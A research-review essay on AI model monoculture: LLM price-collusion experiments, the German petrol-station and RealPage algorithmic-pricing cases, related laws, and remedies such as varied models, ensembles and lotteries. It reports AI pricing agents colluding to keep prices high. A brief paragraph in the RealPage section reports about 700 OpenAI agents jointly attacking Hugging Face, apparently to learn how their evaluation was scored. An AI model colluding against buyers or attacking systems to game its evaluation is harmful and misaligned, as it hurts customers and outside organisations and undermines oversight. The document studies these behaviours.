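The best evidence that differences between models can themselves disrupt collusion comes from pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning. The language model tried to hold a steady price, but the other program kept jumping between prices. Keppo and colleagues don't report what the Q-learning programs charged when paired with each other, so part of the effect could come from those programs rather than from the difference between models. The researchers also used the lower of the two final prices for these pairs, which makes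 the effect look somewhat larger.

They repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs for each, and report the same general pattern. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price, and a mixed pair charged 36% more. But two impatient sellers charged 29% less, so identical pairs averaged only 14% above the competitive price, much less than the mixed pair.

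The two patient GPT-5-mini sellers also set prices too high to maximize their own profit. Their average price of 2.31 was well above the monopoly price and corresponds to a collusion index of only about 0.14. The mixed pair's average price of 2.00 corresponds to an index of about 0.96. Customers paid less when the sellers differed in patience, but the sellers earned profits much closer to those of a successful cartel.

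### Models from four companies

Lee compared models from four companies (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash) and gave every seller the same goal and information. Each market had four sellers, and Lee tested eleven combinations of models. In four combinations, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one company's model and two used another's. In the last, each seller used a different company's model. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds.

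Among identical sellers, the average collusion index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. Which model the sellers used therefore mattered a great deal. To find the effect of mixing, Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the identical markets for the same models:

| Sellers | Index in mixed market | Average index in identical markets | Difference |
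|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | +0.25 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | −0.19 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | +0.06 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 |
| All mixed markets | 0.31 | 0.40 | −0.09 |

The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). This comparison is a fairer test of mixing than comparing a mixed pair only with the most collusive identical pair, because each model accounts for a quarter of the sellers on both sides. Mixing might still reduce collusion moderately, since Lee's margins of error for the separate markets suggest that the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.05.

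The individual rows are less reliable. With seven comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance, and none remained significant on Lee's main test after correction for this. The result for the market with all four models remained significant on a second test, but only just (p = 0.049). For Gemini and GPT, the difference changed sign, from −0.30 in the first ten runs to +0.43 in the next ten.

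Lee's results give mixed support to the argument from similarity. Identical models found a common price immediately, since every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. But in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Gemini and Claude sellers opened at different prices, yet together they reached the highest index of all.

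Among markets without GPT, those with identical sellers settled on stable prices about as often (52 of 60) as those with two models (50 of 60). Markets with identical sellers should have settled more often if copies could predict one another better. Markets that included GPT rarely settled, and none of the 20 all-GPT markets did.

### Low profits at high prices

The all-GPT markets had the lowest collusion index but also the highest average price, 2.62. Their sellers' prices had drifted far above the monopoly price, and the sellers had lost customers. Comparing profits alone therefore leaves out much of the benefit to buyers from mixing models.

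Averaging Lee's results across the compositions gives a price of 2.08 in markets with identical models and 1.72 in mixed markets. Lee also measured how well off buyers were, on a scale where 0 is the monopoly level and 1 is the competitive level. The averages are 0.17 for markets with identical models and 0.55 for mixed ones. Lee doesn't make this comparison, but judging by the margins of error, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

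Most of this gain came from markets with GPT sellers, which charged much less when their rivals were other models. Without GPT, the averages are 0.26 and 0.33. So in this experiment, mixing models helped buyers mainly by preventing prices that were too high even for the sellers, and much less by breaking up successful collusion.

Lee used one set of instructions and each company's cheapest type of model, with reasoning set to the minimum. A model that reasons through the effects of a price might detect that it is losing customers at 3.00. The ranking of companies may therefore be a poor guide to their more capable products, and Lee expects it to change as companies replace their models.

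### When one seller leads

If one seller sets a high price and the others follow, they don't need to think of the same price independently. Economists call this price leadership. In the standard theory, the leader earns less than its followers because they charge slightly less and take some of its customers.

Lee found this pattern when two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers. Gemini opened high, adjusted its price for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped reacting. The Gemini sellers ended at an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers at 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all of Gemini's markets, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller after the first 30 rounds, that seller lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Prices stayed high even though undercutting usually went unpunished, which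 the simple theory of patient sellers doesn't explain.

Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee says the same order appeared when all four competed, but there Claude (0.16) was slightly ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

The leader doesn't always earn less. Keppo and colleagues describe a run in which their larger model held a fairly steady price until their smaller model learned to follow. The larger model then cut its price to about 1.75 while the smaller one stayed near 1.80, and so won customers from its follower. Bichler and colleagues found that leadership was less stable between sellers with different set-ups. One seller established a high price and the other learned to charge less, but the leader sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers back.

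Price leadership is a serious problem for the claim that diversity prevents collusion. When two models differ, one may lead and the other follow, which would let them settle on a price without reasoning in the same way.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Keppo and colleagues describe collusion as fragile when sellers differ, whereas Lee found no significant overall effect of mixing models. The studies mostly varied different things. Keppo and colleagues got lower prices by changing one seller's goal, the information it had, or its basic kind of algorithm. Lee changed only which company's language model each seller used. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the size of the language model, the price hardly moved, which is consistent with Lee's result.

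The number of sellers also differed. When Keppo and colleagues separately tested four copies of their patient model, the price was about 23% above the competitive level. They report a rise of 11%, half what they found with two copies, because they measured it against the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. Lee calculated that the competitive price in the same market with four sellers is 1.33. The four copies still captured less of the possible gain than two did. Their index was roughly 0.57, within the range of Lee's identical markets, compared with 0.91 for two copies.

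Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, while Lee ran every market for the full 200 rounds. A pilot had shown Lee that stopping early would miss later changes, more so for some models than for others.

Neither study measured how similar its models were. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so Lee's mixed markets may have been less diverse than the mix of companies suggests. A more direct test would measure the similarity of many pairs of models on tasks other than pricing, and check whether more similar pairs collude more than expected from how each model behaves with copies of itself.

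### Dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a different kind of collusion. Two firms each chose how much to produce of two products, and the price of each product fell as total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The firms could collude by each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The study used three pairs of identical models and three pairs that combined models from different companies, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

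The researchers compared each run with ordinary competition, grading it from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and how much more one firm dominated each product. When there was no rule against collusion, the average grade across 90 runs was 3.1, and half the runs were in the most severe category. According to Lee's account of the study, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of identical models.

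This supports Lee's finding in a different game, but in that game the models may not have needed to be similar to coordinate. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival, so two quite different models could separately arrive at the same obvious way to divide the market. In Lee's pricing game, the sellers had equal costs and nothing in the market itself pointed to a particular high price.

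Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also told the models in writing not to collude, which made no reliable difference. But when Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a similar instruction, its prices fell almost to cost in three of four pairings. The games and the wording differed, so neither result necessarily holds elsewhere. In the market-division game, a system that monitored the firms and could warn, fine or suspend them cut the share of severe cases from 50% to 5.6%.

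## Pricing software in real markets

Laboratory experiments can show that pricing programs can collude, but not whether software has raised prices in real markets. Software could raise prices in at least three ways. Competitors may give their private data to one service, which uses it to advise all of them. They may follow a common algorithm, whatever data it uses. Or they may run separate algorithms that each learn to avoid price cuts. Using different models would mainly address the second problem, because different models can still use the same pooled data, and different programs can each learn to avoid price cuts.

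### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, according to trade publications. German stations must report every price change to a public database within a minute, so the researchers had detailed prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. But they didn't know which stations used the software.

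Assad, Clark and colleagues had to infer from prices which stations had adopted software. In a 2021 draft of their paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they found the week in which each station's behaviour changed most sharply for each of three measures: how often it changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. This gave 3,323 adopters, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, summarised the version that a journal later accepted, which used the station's responses to oil prices and to local weather instead of the size of its price changes.

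Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can help its stations pay for new technology, and probably doesn't base that decision on conditions at one station. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by about 9% in the draft and 15% in the accepted version.

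Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they should do so at stations with no local competitor as well. In the draft, margins rose by 0.9 cents per litre at stations with a competitor in the same postcode and didn't change significantly at stations without one. The two groups may not actually differ, because the margin of error for stations without competitors included a rise of 0.9 cents. Clark and Ershov report a much stronger effect where stations had competitors, but don't give separate figures.

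### One adopter or two

Comparing postcodes with exactly two stations is more informative. The average margin there rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, when both stations adopted pricing software, but didn't change significantly when only one did. In the accepted version, Clark and Ershov put the rise at almost 40%. They also examine markets with three stations and find a rise only where all three adopted the software.

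The size of the effect is uncertain. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes, and the draft's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The rise also took time to appear, as these estimates from the draft show:

| Time since adoption | Change in margin, one adopter (cents per litre) | Change in margin, two adopters (cents per litre) |
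|---|---|---|
| First six months | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Seven to twelve months | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| More than a year | −0.1 | 3.9 |

Only the 3.9-cent figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. Assad and colleagues think the delay suggests that the programs learned to collude. If the programs had been bad at competing, margins should have jumped at once and then fallen as the programs improved.

The stations' reactions to each other fit this explanation. After both had adopted the software, the chance that one would follow the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. The chance of following a price rise did not increase.

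Undercutting can be unprofitable if rivals respond quickly. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre. One cuts its price by a cent a litre and takes 50 litres an hour from its rival until the rival matches the cut. Over a ten-hour day, the cut raises the first station's profit by €12.50 if the rival takes five hours to respond, but lowers it by about €9.60 if the rival takes five minutes.

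Software can also raise prices when only one seller has it. In a model by Brown and MacKay, a seller with a faster algorithm can push prices up substantially even though its rival cares only about short-run profit and can't collude. In such a market, the difference in the sellers' technology harms customers. The German results don't fit this explanation, because margins didn't rise when only one station adopted the software.

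### Did the stations use the same software?

Keppo and colleagues go too far when they suggest, from the German study, that similar algorithms may be necessary for coordination. The study compares pairs in which both stations seem to have adopted software with pairs in which only one did. The researchers couldn't see who supplied any of the software, so they couldn't compare stations that used the same software with stations that used different software.

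The draft names several firms that sold pricing software, including a2i Systems, Kantify and Kalibrate. Suppliers keep their customer lists private, and the evidence on whether a2i operated in Germany is contradictory. Harrington (2024) describes a2i's software as widely adopted there, and a German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that it was available in the country. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

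Two stations' margins could have risen because both used copies of one program, or because they used different programs that quickly matched price cuts. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The study is good evidence that software weakened competition between neighbouring stations, but until there is a census, it provides little evidence on whether more varied software would have prevented this.

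### RealPage and rival landlords

The American rental market is a clearer case of a shared supplier. RealPage is the largest provider of commercial rent-setting software for apartment buildings there. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage information that competitors would normally keep from each other, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. According to the statement, RealPage used this information to train its models and to recommend rents to competing landlords through two products, AIRM and YieldStar. A third product, LRO, relied on data that each landlord entered.

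Pooled private data can discourage a landlord from cutting rents. Suppose a landlord has ten empty flats and doesn't know how full the neighbouring buildings are. The landlord might lower rents for fear of losing tenants to them. If software with access to the neighbours' records recommends a higher rent because those buildings are almost full, the landlord can wait for someone who will pay it.

Sharing occupancy data could also lower rents when neighbouring buildings have many empty flats. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* that it makes firms compete harder, because they respond to actual conditions instead of average ones. They also argue that firms gain less from colluding when they are nearly full, since they have little room for customers who leave a rival. This is a serious objection to the idea that shared data always raises prices,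 but it concerns only occupancy data. The alleged scheme also included renewal offers and signed leases, which could reveal whether a rival was quietly giving discounts.

Keppo and colleagues say their laboratory results support the theory behind the case, since prices were lower when one seller couldn't see the other's past prices. This support is limited because their experiment hid ordinary prices, many of which a real landlord could find in advertisements, and so didn't test the effect of sharing confidential leases.

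### A shared rule for recommending rents

A shared algorithm can align competitors' prices even if it uses no private data. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) points out that a firm is less uncertain about what its rival will charge when it knows that the rival's software makes the same predictions as its own. However, landlords with the same software would get different recommendations if they entered different information about their buildings.

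The rules built around a model can matter as much as the model. According to the Justice Department, AIRM and YieldStar had "guardrails" that tended to push rents up. The software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' data. It would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling.

Suppose a model calculates rents of $1,400, $1,500 and $1,600 for three flats, and the software then applies a strict floor of $1,450 and a less strict ceiling of $1,550. The floor raises the lowest rent to $1,450, but the highest stays at $1,600, so the average rises from $1,500 to about $1,517. If the ceiling were as strict as the floor, the highest rent would fall to $1,550 and the average would stay at $1,500. The same problem could arise even if landlords used models from different companies, if every company added the same kind of rule.

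Software agents can also act together outside markets. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents acted together in an attack on the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how their evaluation was scored. This finding doesn't establish that they acted together because they were alike.

### How much did rents rise?

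The most useful estimate comes from *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024), which compared American buildings that used pricing software with buildings that didn't. Software made rents more responsive to the local economy, so they rose more in good times and fell more in bad ones. This can be efficient, because lower rents in bad times fill flats that would otherwise stand empty. But a model in which software users coordinated also fitted the rents better than one in which each landlord priced independently. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of a flat priced with the software.

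In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for American renters in 2023. Both figures depend on assumptions about what landlords would have charged without coordinating, which nobody can observe. Neither separates the effect of pooled data from that of a common algorithm. AIRM and YieldStar combined the two, so it is hard to tell how much rents would have fallen if landlords had bought different models but still shared their data.

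### The case in late 2026

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. The state attorney general's office confirmed that North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the settlement (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

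Renters have sued separately in Tennessee. In October 2026 a judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). The settlements cover 41 property companies but not RealPage, and the case against RealPage continues, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*. A further settlement may follow. The judge refused to let state attorneys general join negotiations but said he would consider their objections, according to *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* (Beck, 2026).

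These payments don't prove that the software raised rents. The companies deny wrongdoing. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), noted in their July announcement of the settlements that the court had not decided who was right.

### What the settlement changes

The federal settlement deals mainly with pooled private data. It generally bars RealPage's software from using competing landlords' private data when recommending a rent. RealPage may still train its models on this data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. The company can't build new models that detect geographic differences within the country, though its three existing models may still distinguish between states.

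Some of the settlement's terms also make the recommendations less uniform. Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and each must set its own limits on price changes, with the same limits for increases and decreases. RealPage sometimes fills gaps in a building's records with data from another building, or with an invented demand curve that contains no private data. The settlement prevents competing buildings with different owners from using the same substitute. This requires a small amount of variety even where there is no confidential information to protect.

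But competing landlords can keep using the same models. Lee Hepner, an antitrust lawyer quoted by Common Dreams, objects that "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". He is right that competitors can fix prices without private data, but landlords who use the same public data have not necessarily agreed on anything.

### California's and New York's laws

California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. The data can be public or private. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. Two firms don't break the law merely by buying the same software and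 each deciding independently what to charge.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but is stricter. It applies to services that collect information such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, analyse it by computer and recommend rents or other lease terms. The law forbids companies from supplying such a service to help landlords avoid competing, and forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on the service's recommendations. This law isn't limited to private data either.

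Neither law requires competitors to use different models. The laws also do little about separate algorithms that learn to avoid price cuts, because there may then be no common service and no agreement. Clark and Ershov note that a firm's independent decision to adopt pricing software wouldn't violate competition law in most jurisdictions. They suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag those that keep prices high by punishing a rival's price cuts. The tests would need to include a range of rivals, since Lee found that some models charge very different prices depending on which models they compete against.

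## Competition and deliberate variety as remedies

The new laws on pricing software still allow competitors to use the same model. A government could try to increase variety by making it easier for more suppliers to enter the market, or organisations could deliberately choose different systems. But even if there are many suppliers, their systems may still fail on the same cases.

### The case for more suppliers

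Governments can make it easier to enter a market, for example by paying for computing power that new developers can use. Customers can then switch if one supplier fails, and sellers may find it harder to coordinate. Idowu and colleagues give an example from the French mobile phone market. Before 2012, the three existing operators avoided selling low-cost plans that would have taken customers from their own expensive ones. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market, the existing operators launched cheap brands to compete with it.

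The entry of new firms increased variety in that market, but the incumbents owned the brands they launched in response. An AI company could likewise respond to a new competitor by selling several products built on one model, so counting products would overstate the variety.

A more direct measure would limit the share of a sector that one vendor can serve. The repeated rejections that Bommasani and colleagues found at pymetrics give weak support for such a limit, because the study had no comparable group of applicants who faced several vendors. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for every employer and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. A limit of 50% moves half of the employers to a second vendor, which wrongly rejects 14%. The average rate of wrong rejections rises to 12%, but the share of qualified applicants whom every vendor rejects falls from 10% to 1.4% if the vendors'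 errors are independent, or to 5% if the second vendor also rejects half of the people the first one wrongly rejects.

Such a limit would count vendors rather than models, so two vendors that adapted the same foundation model could both comply while their products made many of the same mistakes. A regulator would have to know which model each product was built on.

### Open models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run or modify the models. These open-weight models let a small company compete without paying to train a foundation model. A company with its own copy can also keep using it if the developer goes out of business.

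But a popular open model can itself become a shared component. By 2021, many language systems shared BERT or T5, which were free to download. Cohen and colleagues show how this can increase joint failures. Suppose half of the available open models give a certain person an 18% chance of a wrong result after adaptation, and the other half give a 2% chance. If three organisations each pick a model at random, the chance that all three fail this person is 0.1%. If they all use the same randomly chosen model, the chance rises to 0.29%.

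Sharing could still be better than the realistic alternative. If the three organisations could only build weaker models of their own, each with an independent 15% chance of failing this person, there would be a 0.34% chance that all three failed. Open models widen choice most when there are several good ones with different origins.

### Does competition reward being different?

Developers have reasons to build similar models. They train on much of the same text, and customers compare their models on the same benchmarks. A developer that gave up some accuracy on common questions to do better on rare ones could fall in the rankings.

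In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) argues that competition also pushes producers toward variety when customers value novelty. In the model, producers use AI to make content of various types. A producer earns a type's full value if nobody else makes it, and less if others do. Producers who use the same AI tool can make its output more or less varied, but they can't change how it ranks possible answers.

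Suppose two producers each choose between two types, worth 3 and 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. If one producer chooses the better type with probability p, its rival earns 3(1 − p/2) on average by choosing that type too, and 1 + p by choosing the other. These are equal when p is 0.8, so each producer settles on choosing the better type 80% of the time, whereas a producer with no rival would always choose it.

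Competition therefore creates some variety, but less than would maximise total value. The two producers each choose the better type 80% of the time, which gives an average total value of 3.6. The average would be 3.8 if both chose it 60% of the time, but each ignores the value it takes from the other by choosing the better type. Raghavan proved that variety grows with the number of producers and with the penalty for overlap, but never exceeds the level that would maximise total value. The total is always at least half of the best possible.

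Raghavan tested these predictions with Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S while trying not to match anyone else's answer. The players used six small open-weight language models on 25 such tasks, and in the main tests players who gave the same answer split the point. They could adjust only the temperature, and raising it makes a model's less likely answers more common. The players settled on higher temperatures when there were more of them, but stayed at or below the best level for the group.

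A player with no rivals did best with Llama 3.1, which gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. In games with more players, most preferred Phi 3.5 because it could produce many different correct answers, whereas much of Llama's variety at high temperatures came from wrong ones. Testing one model at a time would not have revealed this advantage. Raghavan suggests evaluating several models together, so that a distinctive model can score well even if it is less accurate on its own.

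In a second experiment, players chose among four image generators to make app icons from written descriptions, and the player whose image was closest to the real icon won. The generator with the best average result didn't take the whole market, and the images became more varied as players were added.

Raghavan concludes that competition may lead developers to build more varied models. No developers trained models in the experiments, so the results support only the weaker claim that users will spread out across varied models if these already exist. The incentive to build varied models also depends on whether the person choosing a model is harmed when others get similar outputs. An illustrator loses business when rivals produce similar pictures, but a hospital loses nothing when another hospital buys the same diagnostic model. The hospital has little reason to pay for a different one, even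 though a patient who wants a second opinion would benefit if it did.

### When better models serve users worse

Competition can also produce less variety as models improve. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three companies that each answer a yes-or-no question for every user. The right answer is yes for 60% of users. Each user goes to a company that is right about them, choosing at random in a tie, and each company wants as many users as possible.

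At first the three companies can't tell users apart. If all of them answer "yes", each gets a third of the users, but a company that switches to "no" gets the 40% for whom "no" is right. One company therefore switches, and every user can find a correct answer, even though the best single model is wrong 40% of the time.

Better data then lets the companies divide users into two equal groups. The correct answer is no for 60% of the first group and yes for 80% of the second. The best single model is now wrong only 30% of the time. The companies still give different answers to the first group. In the second group, a company that answered no would win only 20% of the users instead of a third, so all three answer yes. One-fifth of that group, or 10% of all users, can't get a correct answer from any company.

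With m equally popular companies, a minority among users who look alike gets a correct answer only if it makes up more than 1/m of them. Six companies would be enough to serve the 20% minority in the example, so new entrants can undo the harm. A small rival may also help. Two equally popular companies would both ignore that minority, so 20% of the second group would get a wrong answer. If one company would attract only a tenth of users when both gave the same answer, it would have more to gain from answering differently, and the paper's formula gives an average error of 11%.

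Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated companies that classified CIFAR-10 images with features from existing image networks. Features that made a single company more accurate sometimes left users worse off when several companies competed. Users did better with the older AlexNet features than with the more accurate ResNet50 features when there were five or eight companies, but worse when there were three or four.

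The harm in the three-company example depends on users knowing which company is right about them, which is plausible for music recommendations but not for a medical diagnosis. If the companies gave the same answers as before, users who chose a company at random would get a wrong answer 47% of the time with the poor data and 33% with the better data. Another assumption is that all the companies share the same data features, as they might if they adapted the same foundation model. A newcomer with different data might recognise the users whom the others get wrong.

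### Choosing systems by where they fail

An organisation that runs several models can deliberately choose ones that differ. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends varying the foundation models, training methods, prompts and approaches to reasoning, and treating unanimity on an unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign. Varying the prompt may be the least useful of these changes. When Raghavan tried 11 prompts at several temperatures with each of the six Scattergories models, the results still grouped perfectly by model.

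A buyer can measure variety by testing candidate models on the same cases and counting the mistakes they share. Suppose that an organisation's main model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases and it wants a second model as a check. When the two disagree, a person finds the right answer:

| | More accurate second model | More different second model |
|---|---|---|
| Second model's own error rate | 12% | 15% |
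| Both wrong, so nobody notices | 8% | 3% |
| Disagreements for a person to settle | 6% | 19% |

The less accurate model is the better check, but using it means people have to review about three times as many cases. Without that review, the organisation would have two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. The organisation would also need to decide who is responsible when both suppliers' models are wrong.

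The count of shared mistakes has to be reliable. With 500 test cases, a 3% overlap is only 15 cases, and the true rate could easily be 2% or 4%. If a buyer tests many models and picks the one with the lowest overlap, that low figure is probably partly luck, so the buyer should check the model again on new cases. The count should also cover mistakes and not just differences, because Cohen and colleagues point out that models can differ greatly and still all misjudge the same person, or agree almost everywhere and still avoid failing together.

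Combining the models into an ensemble gives one answer per case, but each case takes several times as much computation. It can also be hard to explain a decision that changed because one of five models produced a different output. An ensemble is a good way to make one organisation's decisions more accurate, but if every employer uses the same ensemble, they will all make its remaining mistakes.

### What one dataset can't provide

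Organisations that want different models may have only one dataset to train them on. Cohen and colleagues prove that retraining can't always make up for missing data, using a problem in which only one kind of person qualifies. If the sample contains nobody of that kind, the developer sees only people who should be rejected.

Training more models on that sample doesn't help much. An accurate model can approve only a few of the kinds of people missing from it, because nearly all of those approvals would be mistakes. A modest number of models together therefore approve less than half of the missing kinds, and probably not the qualified one.

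More data can reduce the chance that all the models fail on a given person. If γ is the acceptable chance of this happening, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, so each tenfold cut in γ requires about the same number of extra examples.

This is a worst-case result, so it shows that some problems are this hard, but not that problems with ordinary hiring data are. The proof also assumes that some rule the developer is considering would classify everyone perfectly, and that there aren't too many models. If each model is allowed an error rate of 1%, the result covers fewer than 50 models. With enough models, each could approve a different kind of person, and one of them would be right by luck.

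Retraining on the same data with a replicable method can make it less likely that every model fails the same person, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a single model misjudges a person 5% of the time, and the method's answer about that person differs between two samples only 1% of the time when the random choices are held fixed. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that, for at least 90% of datasets, three retrained models all fail on at most 0.8% of attempts. Three models trained on separate datasets would all fail 0.0125% of the time. The data a replicable method needs grows roughly with the square of the required stability, so for a few models, collecting a separate dataset for each usually takes less data overall.

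An organisation that can't collect more data could split what it has and train one model on each half. In theory, the two models can both fail on the same person less often than a single model trained on all the data would fail. Each model will tend to be less accurate, though, and both may still fail on people who are hard to judge.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

A lottery can vary the results without a second model. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. If two patients have nearly equal claims to one kidney, giving it to the patient with the slightly stronger claim leaves the other with nothing. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give both a chance.

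The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give a scarce treatment to someone with a far weaker claim. Jain and colleagues therefore also propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically and the weakest are left out.

Suppose three employers use the same ranking of 1,000 applicants and each can interview 250. If they all interview the top 250, the other 750 get no interview. If each instead interviews the top 125 and draws another 125 at random from the next 250, an average of 656 get none. In simulations with three or more decision-makers, Jain and colleagues found lotteries that cut the share of people rejected everywhere by over 20%, while reducing the expected quality of those selected by about 2 percentage points.

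They also tested lotteries on records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to give help to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 placed in the top quarter got help automatically, and anyone whom only some placed there entered a lottery weighted by the number of models that did:

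| Type of model | Places filled by lottery | Long-term unemployed among those selected, with lottery | Without lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 61.5% | 62.9% |

With decision trees, nearly three-quarters of the places would have depended on which half of the data the developer used. The choice of who got a place was already partly arbitrary, so the lottery reduced accuracy only slightly. But this was a simulation on old records. It also assumed that the people likely to stay unemployed longest had the strongest claims, although a training course may help others more.

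A lottery makes decisions less consistent, because two identical applicants can get different results, and so can one person who applies twice. An organisation can stay accountable by publishing the odds and recording each draw, but it can't give a losing applicant any reason beyond bad luck. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites research that found users strongly dislike randomness in automated decisions. Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries in criminal justice, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts rather than by comparison with other defendants. Lotteries are best suited to interviews and similar opportunities, where many people have similar claims and no one person needs all the places. They can't reduce the number of people who go without a job when the number of jobs is fixed.

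### Repairing one system or defending many

Variety also makes security harder to maintain, because each additional system is another thing to inspect and repair. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that the source of discrimination in hiring is harder to trace when results also depend on how several algorithms interact.

Suppose ten hospitals use the same system and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaching it this year. If they instead use ten different systems, each with an independent 10% chance of a breach, the expected number of breached hospitals is still one. But the chance that at least one is breached rises from 10% to 65%, while the chance that all ten are breached falls from 10% to one in ten billion.

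Whether hospitals are safer with one shared system or with different ones depends on what a single breach can do. If any hospital's system gives access to a common store of patient records, one breach exposes every patient, and a shared system is much safer because different systems give attackers more ways in. If a breach only stops that hospital from working, its neighbours can take its patients, and different systems are safer because they are very unlikely to all stop at once.

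The comparison also assumes that each of the ten systems is as secure as the shared one. If the ten hospitals pooled their security budgets, they might cut the chance of a breach in the shared system to 2%. The expected number of breached hospitals would then fall from 1 to 0.2, though a breach would still affect all ten. A repair also reaches every hospital quickly if one supplier runs the shared system. With an open-weight model, each hospital must update its own copy, so all ten copies can still have a flaw months after the developer has fixed it.

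## Participatory design and wider labelling as remedies

Buying models from several companies adds little variety if the companies all train them on the preferences of the same kinds of people. Some critics therefore want more people to take part in building AI. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) say in *Power to the People?* that people are interested in participation partly because they think it leads to equitable, robust and trustworthy AI, but that there is little clarity about what participation is expected to do.

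A developer can recruit more varied people to label data, consult the public about a model's rules, or share power over whether and how to build a system. For example, a hospital that wants software to prioritise patients could pay nurses from many backgrounds to grade the software's answers, survey patients about how cautious it should be, or let a patients' council stop the project, which the nurses and surveyed patients could not do.

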